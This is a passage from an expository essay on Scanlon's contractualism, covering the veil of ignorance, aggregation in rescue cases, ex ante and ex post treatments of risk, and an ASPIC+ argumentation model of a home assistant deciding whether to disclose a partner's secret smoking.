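Rawls's veil of ignorance is the best-known method of turning a question about many people into a question about one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the veil hides from the parties their own personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances.

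The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea to argue for a form of utilitarianism. In his 1982 essay, Scanlon divides the argument into three stages. First, a moral principle must be acceptable from an impartial point of view. Second, judging impartially means judging as if you did not know whose position, tastes and preferences you would have. Third, without that knowledge, you should choose as if you had an equal chance of being anyone. A self-interested chooser would then pick the principle with the highest average well-being.

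Scanlon objects that a gamble of this kind may be rational and still be one that people could reasonably reject. He compares a principle A, which has the highest average but leaves some people, the Losers, extremely badly off, with a more equal principle E. To add numbers to his example, suppose A puts 95 people at 10 and 5 people at 0, while E puts all 100 at 9. The averages are 9.5 and 9, so Harsanyi's chooser selects A. But each Loser would be 9 better off under E, and everyone else would be only 1 worse off.

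For Scanlon, the strength of the Losers' complaint depends on both how badly off they are and how much they would gain from E, compared with what others would lose. If they were at 8.5 under A instead of 0, they would gain only 0.5 from E, while each of the other 95 people would still lose 1. The strongest-objection rule would then select A. A chooser behind the veil who cared only about the worst position she might end up in would still select E. So contractualism can disagree with the veil whether the chooser takes risks or avoids them.

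Both choosers satisfy anonymity and would also satisfy convergence. If everyone behind the veil has the same information, aim and attitude to risk, they will all choose alike. But their agreement adds nothing, because they have in effect become a single person choosing for herself, which is how Q(intra) is set up. She may think a 5 per cent risk of being a Loser is worth taking, but the five actual Losers bear the loss itself and never agreed to take that risk.

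Scanlon accepts the veil of ignorance in one sense. If no one could reasonably reject a principle, then everyone has reason to agree to it, so I would have reason to agree to it without knowing who I was. This is true whether I had an equal chance of being anybody or one chance in a million of being a Loser. The probabilities make no difference because the argument starts from what people could reasonably reject. Harsanyi argues in the opposite direction, using the gamble over who I would be to explain what is impartially acceptable.

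A defender of the veil could try to build in the reason that separates Q(inter) from Q(intra). Someone who doesn't know her own tastes might want to keep her options open, and so hesitate to make the organ pool compulsory. But she would value the freedom to choose only as one more possible benefit to herself, without asking whether she may take it away from others who have good reason to want it.

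Role-taking leaves the same gap, because a judge who has imagined every position still has to decide how to combine what she has learned. The utilitarians' impartial spectator feels everyone's pleasures and pains as his own and adds them up as if they belonged to one life. A contractualist who has imagined the same people's lives asks which of those people has a sufficient reason to object.

Scanlon recommends both imagining yourself in another's place and imagining that you don't know your own position, to correct the tendency to take your own advantage more seriously than the burdens it puts on others. For that purpose, it makes sense to remove names and ranks from a description and see whether the verdict changes, and researchers have run comparable checks on language models by rewording the same case. However, it matters which facts are hidden. The manager of the flats would judge more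 fairly if he didn't know whether he would be the deaf tenant, but he would approve the bell again if he didn't know that there was a deaf tenant.

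## How does the test handle numbers of people and risk?

Suppose a rising tide has stranded one swimmer on a rock and five on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock in time. Most people think she must save the five. Scanlon's 1998 theory has trouble explaining why, because it relies on bilateral comparison, which weighs one person's objection against only the strongest opposing reason.

The lone swimmer can object to a principle that lets the rescuer save the five, because he would drown, and each of the five can object on the same ground to a principle that lets her save him. One of the five cannot strengthen her objection by mentioning the other four, because their deaths do not happen to her. The strongest objection on each side is therefore the loss of one life. Since these objections are equally strong, the rescuer has no duty to save the five.

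Philosophers have responded to this tie in several ways, which Scanlon traces to bilateral comparison. Elizabeth Anscombe thought the rescuer wrongs no one, whichever rock she chooses. Véronique Munoz-Dardé agrees, but thinks the rescuer should then do the most good by saving the five. John Taurek suggested tossing a coin. His reason, as Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, is that a coin gives everyone an equal and positive chance, while a rule of saving the greater number gives the lone swimmer none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the coin even seems to pass the contractualist test, because any other principle leaves somebody with less than an even chance. But an average of three of the six drown if the rescuer tosses a coin, compared with one if she goes straight to the five.

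### The tie-breaking argument

In 1998 Scanlon tried to explain why a rescuer who can reach only one of two rocks should save two people rather than one. A is on one rock, and B and C are on the other. If B were alone there, his claim to be rescued would balance A's. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie when C is there too, C can complain that she is acting exactly as she would if he were absent, although his life is also at stake. Scanlon therefore argued that C's claim should break the tie.

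Otsuka objected that C's claim decides the case against A only in combination with B's. C's claim alone ties with A's, and so does B's. A therefore loses to the combined claims of a group, which Scanlon's ban on pooling objections was supposed to rule out.

Scanlon now accepts this. C's complaint that his presence makes no difference is a criticism of bilateral comparison, which leaves C out even though contractualism is supposed to take everyone's reasons into account. The complaint is not a further personal reason for rejecting the principle.

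### Matching reasons one by one

In the 2025 manuscript, Scanlon therefore gives up bilateral comparison. An objector still needs a sufficient *personal* reason, but must now consider all the opposing reasons, not just the strongest.

This involves adding reasons together, but only in the way any one person does. Scanlon's example is a father deciding whether to stay late to work on a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together, these two reasons to go home can affect whether he should stay. Similarly, if A is deciding whether to reject a principle that permits saving B and C, their two deaths are both reasons for A not to reject it.

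To work out when these reasons are enough, Scanlon adapts an idea from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, who hold that equivalent reasons of different people can counterbalance each other. Counterbalanced reasons are still reasons, but only the unmatched ones decide. His argument amounts to a procedure with four steps:

1. Write down the objector's own reason for rejecting the principle.
2. List the reasons other people have against rejecting it.
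3. Find the people who, like the objector, would be better off without the principle, and match each of their reasons with an equivalent reason from step 2.
4. Match the objector's own reason with any opposing reason that remains, and see what is left.

The table applies these steps to three rescues in which everyone's life is at stake.

| Groups | Objection | Opposing reasons | Matched by | Left over |
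|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, C | A objects to a principle permitting the rescue of B and C | B's, C's | A's own | One opposing reason |
| A or B, C | B objects to a principle permitting the rescue of A | A's | C's | B's own reason |
| A, B, C or W, X, Y, Z | W objects to a principle permitting the rescue of A, B and C | A's, B's, C's | X's, Y's, Z's | W's own reason |
| A, B or C, D | A objects to a principle permitting the rescue of C and D | C's, D's | B's, then A's own | Nothing |

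In the first case, A cannot reasonably reject a principle that permits saving B and C, but B can reject one that permits saving A. The rescuer must therefore save B and C. She must save W, X, Y and Z for the same reason. In general, suppose the objector's group has n members and the opposing group has m. The reasons of the other n − 1 members of the objector's group can match every opposing reason when n − 1 is at least m, so the objector's own reason is left unmatched exactly when her group is larger.

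When two people are on each rock, every claim is matched by one on the other rock, so A has no sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save C and D. By the same reasoning, C cannot reject one that lets her save A and B. She may therefore go to either rock. (If a tie were enough for rejection, both choices would be wrong, as in the case of the life vest.) But if she chooses by skin colour, the people she leaves behind could object that they lost the equal chance they would have wanted from a coin toss. Counting lives does not take this objection into account, so someone has to add it to the list of reasons.

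The procedure also applies to Taurek's proposal to toss a coin when the groups are unequal. Compared with saving the five, a coin toss raises the lone swimmer's chance of survival from zero to 50% and lowers the chance of each of the five from 100% to 50%. If his gain and each of their losses are equally strong reasons, one of the five can balance his reason against that of another person in her group and still have her own. She can then reasonably reject a principle that permits the rescuer to toss a coin.

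### Does the asymmetry change any verdict?

Scanlon acknowledges that this procedure is surprisingly asymmetric, because reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not. X, Y and Z can weaken the case against W's rejection by matching the reasons of A, B and C. But their deaths are not W's reason for objecting, and if she had no reason of her own, their deaths would give her no ground for rejection.

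When everyone faces the same harm, the asymmetry doesn't change what the rescuer should do. They should save the larger group, just as if we added up the lives. Any member of that group can be the objector, with the others' support.

The asymmetry may matter when the harms are unequal. Suppose that three cases of paralysis are equivalent to two deaths, and that a doctor can either save Dan's life or prevent Eve and Fay from being paralysed. On this scale, two cases of paralysis outweigh one death, so simple addition favours Eve and Fay. Dan cannot reject a principle permitting the doctor to help them, because their reasons together outweigh his.

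Whether Eve can reject a principle that permits the doctor to save Dan depends on how Fay's reason counts against Dan's. Fay is the only other person on Eve's side, and her paralysis is not equivalent to Dan's death. If only equivalent reasons can counterbalance each other, Dan's reason remains in full and is stronger than Eve's. No one can then reject either principle, so the doctor may choose. If Fay's reason can instead cancel part of Dan's, what remains is weaker than Eve's own reason, and the doctor must help Eve and Fay. Scanlon discusses how many cases of paraplegia might counterbalance one death, but he gives no rule for partial matches, which a formal version would need.

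The requirement that objections be personal also matters when no one has a personal objection. Parfit imagines a community choosing an energy policy that would slightly benefit its present members but greatly lower the quality of life more than a century later. The policy would also change who is born. The people living then would have lives worth living and would never have existed under the alternative, so the chosen policy is worse for none of them. However many of them there are, none has a personal objection for the others to support. Parfit therefore thought people should be able to reject principles on impersonal grounds, such as the badness of outcomes.

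Scanlon's revision also explains who is wronged. If the rescuer saves A, B and C, she wrongs each of the other four, because each of them could reject every principle that permits this. Kamm has observed that leaving a larger group behind is a greater wrong, and Scanlon explains this by the number of people the rescuer wrongs.

In *Nonlegislative Justification*, Murphy reports R. Jay Wallace's worry about letting numbers matter in this way. For Wallace, contractualism is appealing because it explains how we can owe something to a particular individual. It works best if her claim depends on what a principle would do to her life compared with what the alternatives would do to other individuals' lives. On the revised view, W's claim to rescue depends on who else is on her rock. If X, Y and Z swam away, she would lose her claim, although she would be in just as much danger.

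Scanlon can reply that the others do not strengthen W's reason, but only reduce the burden that her rejecting the principle would place on other people. If the rescuer must save the larger group, W's claim has to depend on the others somehow.

### Jack's forty years

Parfit wanted to go further and drop the ban on pooling objections, which he called the Individualist Restriction. He thought utilitarians reach bad conclusions because they do not care how benefits are distributed, not because they add benefits up.

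Parfit compares two situations in which doctors are treating Jack and some other patients, all aged 25. In one, Jack will die at 30 without treatment, while the others will live to 70. The doctors can give Jack 40 more years, or give each of the others five more. He finds it fairly plausible that they should help Jack, even if they could instead help twenty or more of the others.

In the other situation, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give Jack 40 more years and the others nothing, or give everyone, including Jack, five more. Bilateral comparison favours Jack even if there are a million others, because none of them can gain as much as he can. Parfit says this conclusion is clearly false. He would help everyone even if there were only six other patients, although this would provide 35 years in total instead of 40.

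Parfit concludes that each of the others must be able to speak on behalf of the group and appeal to the total benefit. But counterbalancing can give nearly the same result without letting anyone do that. Suppose Tom, one of the other patients, objects to a principle that permits the doctors to give Jack the 40 years. Tom would lose five years under it, and Jack would lose 35 if Tom's objection succeeded. If a year counts the same for everyone, the reasons of seven other patients who would each lose five years can counterbalance Jack's. Tom's own reason is then left over, so his objection succeeds when there are at least eight patients besides Jack.

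The threshold would be lower if we gave equality extra weight, as Parfit does. It should be much higher when the others will live to 70 anyway, because Jack is then so much worse off than they are. So a checker must adjust the exchange rate between 40 years and five according to how badly off people would be without the benefit.

Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few greater ones. Some cases seem easy, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a choice between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people a hundred years minus a day of it. Bilateral comparison favors the one person, but almost any exchange rate between severity and numbers would favor the million.

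But exchange rates between harms that each seem sensible can lead to a bad result when we combine them. Suppose that for each harm there is a slightly milder one, that it is worse for two people to suffer the milder harm than for one person to suffer the original, and that twenty such steps take us from death to a spoiled evening. Then 2²⁰ spoiled evenings, or about a million, would be worse than one death. To avoid this conclusion, we must either reject one of the steps or deny that we can always combine them.

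### The technician and the football match

Scanlon's best-known case about small benefits is the Transmitter Room. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He will suffer severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match that many people are watching. It seems obvious that the station should help him, however many viewers there are.

In 1998 Scanlon explained this by the ban on adding up different people's benefits. No single viewer's pleasure is as important as Jones's pain, so Jones's pain takes priority. In 2025 he explains it by saying that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision.

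In this case, the viewers can appeal to more than their enjoyment, because the company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and they may have planned their evening around it or even paid for it. Scanlon therefore treats the case like the promise to help Ben move house, and asks whether relieving Jones's pain is sufficient reason to break the company's assurance to them. He thinks it clearly is, so the company no longer owes them an uninterrupted match and there are no reasons of this kind to add up. Scanlon argues that if even an assurance has no force here, neither does the enjoyment of strangers who received no assurance.

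This also explains why the number of viewers matters when the station shuts down its transmitter for routine maintenance. Maintenance doesn't release the company from its obligations, since the company can schedule the work for a time when few people are watching. The viewers' enjoyment counts in the maintenance case only, though it is the same in both cases.

Scanlon's account handles the contrast well, but it seems to bring bilateral comparison back at an earlier stage. To find out whether Jones's pain cancels the company's assurance, we compare the pain with what the company owes *each* viewer, because considering the assurances to all the viewers together would already be adding them up. So numbers count only after the reasons have passed this bilateral comparison.

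If Jones only had a mild itch, the viewers' reasons would presumably count again. A checker would therefore need a judgment of whether each reason is relevant in each decision, and could not rely on a permanent list.

### Adding up only the relevant claims

Kamm drew Scanlon's attention to relevance with her idea of "irrelevant utilities". If we can save only one of two people, and saving one of them would also let us cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not decide whom we save.

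Alex Voorhoeve has developed the idea into a rule for adding up claims. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and one should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims. To decide whether a claim is strong enough, he asks whether someone facing the smaller harm could permissibly spare himself instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Victor Tadros, who defends another restricted form of aggregation, says that a reason like Jones's pain *disables* the viewers' reasons rather than outweighs them. Scanlon adopts this description. Erik Zhang has pointed out that Scanlon already recognised the importance of relevance in 1998. Scanlon agrees, but says it took him much longer to see how relevance could explain when numbers count.

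A threshold makes relevance easier to check, but it can produce a circular ranking. For example, a death might have a strength of 100, a lost leg 30 and a broken finger 8, with a claim counting only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Smaller claims relevant? | Totals | Whom we help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or four lost legs | Yes | 100 against 120 | The four |
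| Four lost legs or twenty broken fingers | Yes | 120 against 160 | The twenty |
| One death or twenty broken fingers | No | 100 against 0 | The one |

We would help the four people with leg injuries rather than the one who is dying, the twenty with finger injuries rather than the four, and the dying person rather than the twenty. This cycle results from refusing to let a series of such comparisons lead to the conclusion that a million spoiled evenings outweigh one death. If the rescuer can help only one of the three groups, she needs a further rule.

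Scanlon thinks relevance depends partly on the decision and on how people are related, as with the neighbour who cares whom Ann marries. A threshold of seriousness also cannot represent this. But Scanlon's account may produce the same circle, since broken fingers could be relevant to lost legs without being relevant to a death.

### One chance in a million

So far, we have known who would suffer each harm. Now suppose that an activity gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each of them has only a tiny objection in advance. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is

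1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The result depends on how the risks are linked.

| How the risks are linked | Each person's risk | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives or everyone dies | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| The risks are independent | 1 in a million | About 63% | 1 |
| Exactly one person dies, chosen by lot | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 |

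According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), contractualists disagree about whether people should object from a standpoint before or after they know how things turn out. On an *ex ante* view, people object to their prospects. If a principle gives someone a chance p of a loss L, her objection has size p × L. On an *ex post* view, people object to what actually happens to them, so whoever suffers the loss has an objection of size L. Scanlon defended an ex post view in 1998 but had endorsed the ex ante view by 2013.

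The example of driving seems to support the ex ante view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In advance, Bob has good reason to accept a tiny risk of death for these benefits. Afterwards, his objection is that he has died, and no one else would have lost as much if driving had been forbidden. The ex post view therefore seems to forbid driving and almost any other useful activity that eventually kills someone. Scanlon earlier answered that people may take such risks if they take reasonable precautions, but critics doubted that an ex post view could justify this.

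Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, makes a similar argument with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The risky vaccine has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for each child, so about a thousand children will die and the rest will be unharmed.

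Ex ante, each child has reason to prefer the risky vaccine. Ex post, if we use bilateral comparison, a dead child's objection is stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg, so we must use the safe vaccine. Frick thinks this conclusion is wrong. If Clara were the only child, it would make sense to choose the risky vaccine for her, and she would have no complaint if she was unlucky. He sees no reason for this to change when a million children each take the same gamble.

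### The mine in the field

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of an unexploded mine favours the ex post view. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

If pneumonia counts as a harm of 1 and the mine injury as a harm of 10, your objection to going out is 1. Each labourer has a 1% chance of injury, so each one's objection to your staying in bed is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. On a bilateral ex ante view, you may therefore stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau argues that we already know somebody will suffer the injury, and that not knowing who is no reason to discount it. On the ex post view, the comparison is between 10 and 1, so you must remove the mine.

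Both examples look different if we replace bilateral comparison with counterbalancing. Each of the 100 labourers has a prospective objection of 0.1, so ten of them together can match your pneumonia. Even an ex ante view can therefore require you to remove the mine, if a 1 per cent risk is relevant to the decision.

An ex post view can also favour the risky vaccine. Compared with the safe one, it spares about 999,000 children paralysis and kills 1,000, a ratio of 999 to 1. Clara faces the same ratio when she compares a 999 in 1,000 chance of avoiding paralysis with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, but she is comparing outcomes within her own life, whereas the ex post comparison is between different children. As with the questions about organs, a trade that is reasonable for one person may not be reasonable to impose on others.

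Counterbalancing therefore brings the two views closer to each other and to utilitarianism, because both now come near to comparing expected totals. The remaining differences depend largely on which harms are relevant, for instance whether a paralysed leg counts at all against a child's death.

### When we learn who the victims are

Suppose a gene makes the risky vaccine ineffective, and a genetic test can identify the thousand children who carry the gene. Before the test, each child faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a bilateral ex ante view favours the risky vaccine. Afterwards, those thousand children know that the risky vaccine will not save them. Their objection to it is now based on the full difference between death and a paralysed leg, so the view favours the other vaccine, even though the genetic test has not changed what either vaccine would do to anyone.

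Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, objects to giving this kind of difference moral importance and recommends an ex post view. Frick thinks identified victims have a stronger complaint, and criticises ex post views for treating the two groups alike. If he is right, officials could change what they owe the children by deciding not to test them. A defender of his view would need to add a separate duty to find out who is at risk.

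Two of Kamm's cases show why the distinction is still tempting. Many people would allow a city's ambulances to speed to hospital if this saved five passengers for every pedestrian it killed. Far fewer would tell a driver not to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if five passengers would die because she braked. Everyone might have accepted both policies in advance, but once a pedestrian is in front of the ambulance, that person's chance of being killed is no longer small.

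Scanlon raised a similar problem in 1998, when he rejected the ex ante view. Suppose a rule selects a few people at random and forces them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. If the research is valuable enough, everyone has better prospects under the rule, yet the rule seems clearly wrong. A defender of the ex ante view could require every stage of a policy to be acceptable to each person. The lottery might pass, but forcing a selected person into the laboratory would not. This requirement gives the pedestrian the same protection, but it makes the verdict depend on how we divide a policy into stages.

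Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting objections by *objective* risk, which doesn't depend on what people know. If the children's genes already determine who will die, a thousand of them have an objective risk of nearly 1, even before anyone tests them. We can know that somebody has this objection without knowing who, but we first need to know whether the outcome is already settled or still a matter of chance. We can't learn that from evidence that a thousand in a million will die.

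Ex ante views have other difficulties. Suppose one programme reduces 10,000 people's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and another reduces 100 people's risk from 20 per cent to zero. The first saves 50 lives on average and the second saves 20, but a bilateral ex ante view favours the second because each person in it gains more. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism captures people's intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can capture all of them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view often cannot explain why we should compensate the victims of risky everyday activities.

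### Counting both the harm and the risk

Some philosophers combine the two views. In response to Kamm's ambulance case, James Lenman lets people assess general policies in advance but also protects an identified person from sacrifice. But if an objection from either perspective is enough to reject a principle, the mine case is again a problem. You are certain to get pneumonia if you get up, while no labourer yet has more than a 1 per cent chance of injury. If your certainty gives you the stronger objection, you are permitted to stay in bed.

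Suikkanen instead keeps the ex post perspective but lets people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have lived under. He calls this "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism and argues that it avoids the main problems of both views. Counting the risk makes sense because people have reason to want security even if nothing goes wrong. Labourers who never step on the mine, for example, can still object to having had to work in a field where they might.

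It is hard to say how much the risk adds. In the vaccine case, the child who dies suffers much worse harm than a paralysed leg. If we compare individuals, we can favour the risky vaccine only if facing certain paralysis is worse than facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of death by enough to outweigh that difference. We must also avoid double-counting when a risk becomes an actual harm.

### What a checker would need to know

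These views require different information, even when they recommend the same action.

| View | What someone must supply | What the verdict is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each standpoint's chance of every outcome, and the date and evidence on which that chance rests | New information about who is at risk |
| Objective ex ante | The actual chances, whatever people believe about them | Whether the outcome is already settled |
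| Ex post | The harms people will suffer, how many will suffer each, and how their risks are linked | The size of the population and luck |
| Risk-acknowledging ex post | The harms, the risks people lived under and a rule for combining them | How much living under a risk counts |

If we add up reasons, every row also needs exchange rates between harms and judgments about which reasons are relevant. On an ex ante view, the exchange rates must also cover chances of harm.

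The description problem also arises in the ex ante case, where the choice of standpoints can settle the verdict before anyone applies a rule. The probability of death depends on how the standpoint is described. "A child receiving the vaccine" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, while "a child with the gene receiving the vaccine" is certain to die.

The ex post approach raises a problem of timing. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, there is a 37 per cent chance that no one dies. If objections depend on what actually happens, no one can apply the test until it is too late to act on the answer. If they depend on what we can foresee, we need to decide how likely a death must be before we count it. With ten million people, the chance that someone dies rises from 63 per cent to about 99.995 per cent. An activity could therefore be permissible in a small country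 and wrong in a large one, even though each person's risk is the same.

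## Can the test be run as a contest between arguments?

The rules for comparing, adding and matching objections all start from a finished list. They leave out the arguing that produces the list, such as whether someone is entitled to object or has given up his objection by consenting. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence, try to include these steps. They represent each objection as an argument with premises and a conclusion, record which arguments conflict, and work out which ones can still be accepted.

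### How an argument survives

For example, Ann has promised to help Ben move house. Argument P is that she should go to Ben because she promised. Argument S is that she should stay because a stranger needs her help. P and S attack each other because their conclusions are opposite. Argument D is that the stranger's need no longer gives Ann a reason to stay, because a doctor is already looking after him. D attacks S, and nothing attacks D.

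To find the survivors, we first accept every argument that no other argument defeats, which here is only D. We then reject every argument that an accepted one defeats, which rules out S. Only S defeated P, so we can now accept P, and Ann should go to Ben. The set of accepted arguments, D and P, is the *grounded extension*. It is the smallest set that meets three conditions: its members don't defeat one another, it defeats every argument that defeats a member, and it contains every argument it defends in this way.

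P and S would defeat each other if D were absent. We would have no undefeated argument to start from, so the grounded extension would be empty and Ann would get no answer.

ASPIC+ is a widely used system for building such arguments. It starts with ordinary premises, which people may dispute, and axioms, which they may not. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption in favour of them. An argument can be attacked in three ways. *Undermining* means denying an ordinary premise, for example by arguing that the stranger isn't hurt. *Rebutting* means supporting the opposite conclusion, as S does against P. *Undercutting* means denying that a defeasible rule applies in this case, as D does for the link between the stranger's need and Ann's duty to stay.

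An undercut always succeeds. Attacks of the other two kinds succeed, and so count as defeats, unless the attacking argument is less preferred than its target. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) treats preference as a relation between arguments and doesn't require us to rank every pair. That suits Scanlon, who thinks we can rank only some reasons against others. But if neither P nor S ranks below the other, they defeat each other, so the output would not distinguish arguments that are equally strong from arguments that can't be compared.

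### One reason in each argument

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses ASPIC+ to model Scanlon's test. The intended application is household machines, such as smart appliances and social robots, that may need to justify a decision to everyone who lives in the home.

The framework starts from a list of values, such as privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. For each value, a person gives a fact a weight based on how strongly they think it promotes or violates that value. Each person also has a threshold for each value, and a reason counts only if its weight reaches that threshold. A fact that matters to both someone's privacy and their autonomy gives them two separate reasons.

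The weights and thresholds come from earlier work by Wyner, Zurek and others. In that work, each person has a separate set of arguments, and the group accepts only those that survive in every set. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think this is too cautious for moral decisions. Suppose a self-driving car must either run over a pedestrian or turn and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong argument for turning and the car's owner has a weak one against it, but there may be no argument that survives in both sets. The 2026 framework therefore puts everyone's reasons into a single contest.

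Each argument in this contest normally contains one person's reason and concludes either *a*, "do the act", or ¬*a*, "do not do it". No rule may use *a* or ¬*a* as a premise, so no derivation of the verdict can be circular. This restriction doesn't prevent the circularity that worried Scanlon's critics, because somebody may have chosen the weights with the verdict in mind.

Arguments for and against the act rebut each other, and the one whose last rule has the higher weight wins. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) focuses on two ways of ranking arguments, by their last link and by their weakest link. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use the last link because, in their framework, only the last step brings in a moral reason, while the earlier steps are factual.

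### The secret cigarette

In their worked example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now interacting with another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to tell them. We can call the smoker Sam and the partner Rita. The act *a* is telling Rita that Sam smoked.

The example uses two values, and every threshold is 2. The weights show how much the sensitivity of this information matters to each person.

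| Value | Sam | Rita |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Rita's privacy reason falls below the threshold, so it drops out. The other three stay in because a weight equal to the threshold is enough.

The axioms are that Sam owns the information and Rita does not, that Rita would receive it and Sam would not, and that Sam has not consented. There are four rules, in which *x* can be either person:

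1. If *x* owns the information and is not its receiver, *x* has a privacy concern.
2. If *x* has a privacy concern and a privacy reason that passed the threshold, do not disclose.
3. If *x* owns the information and consents, rule 2 does not apply to *x*.
4. If *x* is the receiver and has an autonomy reason that passed the threshold, disclose.

Rules 1 and 2 produce Sam's argument for silence, with a weight of 3. Rule 4 produces Rita's argument for disclosure, with a weight of 2, because knowing about the cigarette would let her make better-informed choices. Sam also has an autonomy reason that passed the threshold, but he can't use rule 4 because he is not the receiver.

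Sam's argument is preferred to Rita's, so his defeats hers and hers does not defeat his. The grounded extension therefore contains the argument for silence, and the assistant does not tell Rita.

### What changes the verdict

We can vary the example to see what the verdict depends on. In each row of this table, everything else stays as it was.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Silence |
| Rita's autonomy reason rises to 3 | No verdict |
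| Rita's autonomy reason rises to 4 | Disclosure |
| Sam consents | Disclosure |
| Sam's privacy reason falls to 1 | Disclosure |
| A thousand more people would receive the news, each with an autonomy reason of 2 | Silence |

When both reasons weigh 3, neither argument is less preferred, so they defeat each other and neither is in the grounded extension. If the assistant waits for one argument to win, it stays silent, so in practice Sam wins every tie unless the designer has chosen another default.

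Unlike a change in the weights, Sam's consent produces an argument that undercuts rule 2, so his argument for silence fails however much he cares about privacy. Rita's argument is then unopposed. Formal argumentation improves on a table of numbers here because it can show that consent removes an objection instead of merely outweighing it.

Where no such exception applies, the outcome depends only on M, the highest weight of any argument for the act, and N, the highest weight of any argument against it. If M is greater than N, no opposing argument can defeat the strongest argument for the act. That argument is therefore in the grounded extension, and it defeats every argument on the other side. If N is greater, the act loses in the same way. If M equals N, the strongest argument on each side defeats every argument on the other, and there is no verdict. This is the strongest-objection rule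 for two options, except that it compares the weights people assign instead of the losses they would suffer.

As long as the threshold is the same for everyone and every value, raising it can't reverse the result. In the original example, a threshold of 3 leaves only Sam's argument, and a threshold of 4 leaves none. But if Sam alone has a privacy threshold of 4, his argument drops out and the assistant tells Rita.

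### An act without a principle

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe Scanlon's theory as a test of principles, but their framework evaluates a single act. To apply Scanlon's test, we would have to ask what life would be like under a principle that let home assistants pass on what they observe whenever someone else has an interest in knowing. People could not be confident that smoking, crying or phoning a doctor at home would stay private. Rita has as much reason as Sam to want that confidence, although in this case she is the one who wants to know.

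Scanlon adds that when others accept limits on what they may look into, people have the status of having certain parts of their lives regarded as off limits. One disclosure about one cigarette has little effect on that status or on people's confidence, so a weight assigned to that disclosure could easily leave out both.

The framework also leaves out alternative principles. Not telling Rita might mean saying nothing unless she asks, refusing to answer if she asks, or assuring her that Sam hasn't smoked. She has a much stronger objection to being lied to than to not being told, but the framework represents all three as ¬*a*. Another possible principle would have the assistant urge Sam to tell her himself. A designer could add a separate symbol for each of these, but would then need rules for comparing several options at once.

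The framework also considers one action at a time and ignores cumulative effects, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. Rita might have little reason to object to not being told about one cigarette, but far more reason to object to a device that helps Sam hide his smoking for ten years. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues mean the framework to model a hypothetical negotiation, or "virtual bargaining", but they point out that it gives a single verdict without letting people answer one another and revise their positions.

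### Whose weights?

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to meet Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic by building them from values that anyone could appeal to. But the weights and thresholds still belong to particular people. If Sam has come to think that his privacy doesn't matter, his weight falls to 1 and his objection disappears, which is the same problem as with the very self-sacrificing person.

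They defend the filter by saying that people can't reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values. Scanlon holds almost the opposite view, since he asks whether someone in Sam's position has reason to want control over this information, and Sam can be wrong about that.

A designer could repair the framework using what it already contains, by giving the same weight to everyone whose secret is at stake and letting the consent rule cover people who don't mind disclosure. A person who cared little about privacy could then permit the assistant to reveal his secret, but the assistant could not treat his lack of concern as permission.

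Shared weights would also reduce the risk of manipulation. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could adjust their weights to control which arguments win. Rita can win by reporting 4 instead of 2. Sam can then report 5, and if the scale has a maximum, both will soon report it and every dispute will end in a tie. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in real use, designers will assign the weights or infer them from context. This makes it harder for Sam and Rita to exaggerate, but it lets the designer decide whose reason weighs more.

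The framework puts everyone's reasons for every value on one scale, whoever sets the weights. It compares weights without adding them, so it needs only their order, not a common unit. But someone still has to decide that 3 for Sam's privacy ranks above 2 for Rita's autonomy, and neither ASPIC+ nor Scanlon's theory gives a method for deciding this. If we left the two reasons unranked, as ASPIC+ allows, there would be no verdict.

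Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also concede that they connect the ranking of arguments to reasonable rejection only informally. Their rule treats any difference in weight as decisive, however small. Sam may have the stronger reason, but Scanlon's test is about the further judgment that Rita's reason is insufficient.

### Morality in the rules

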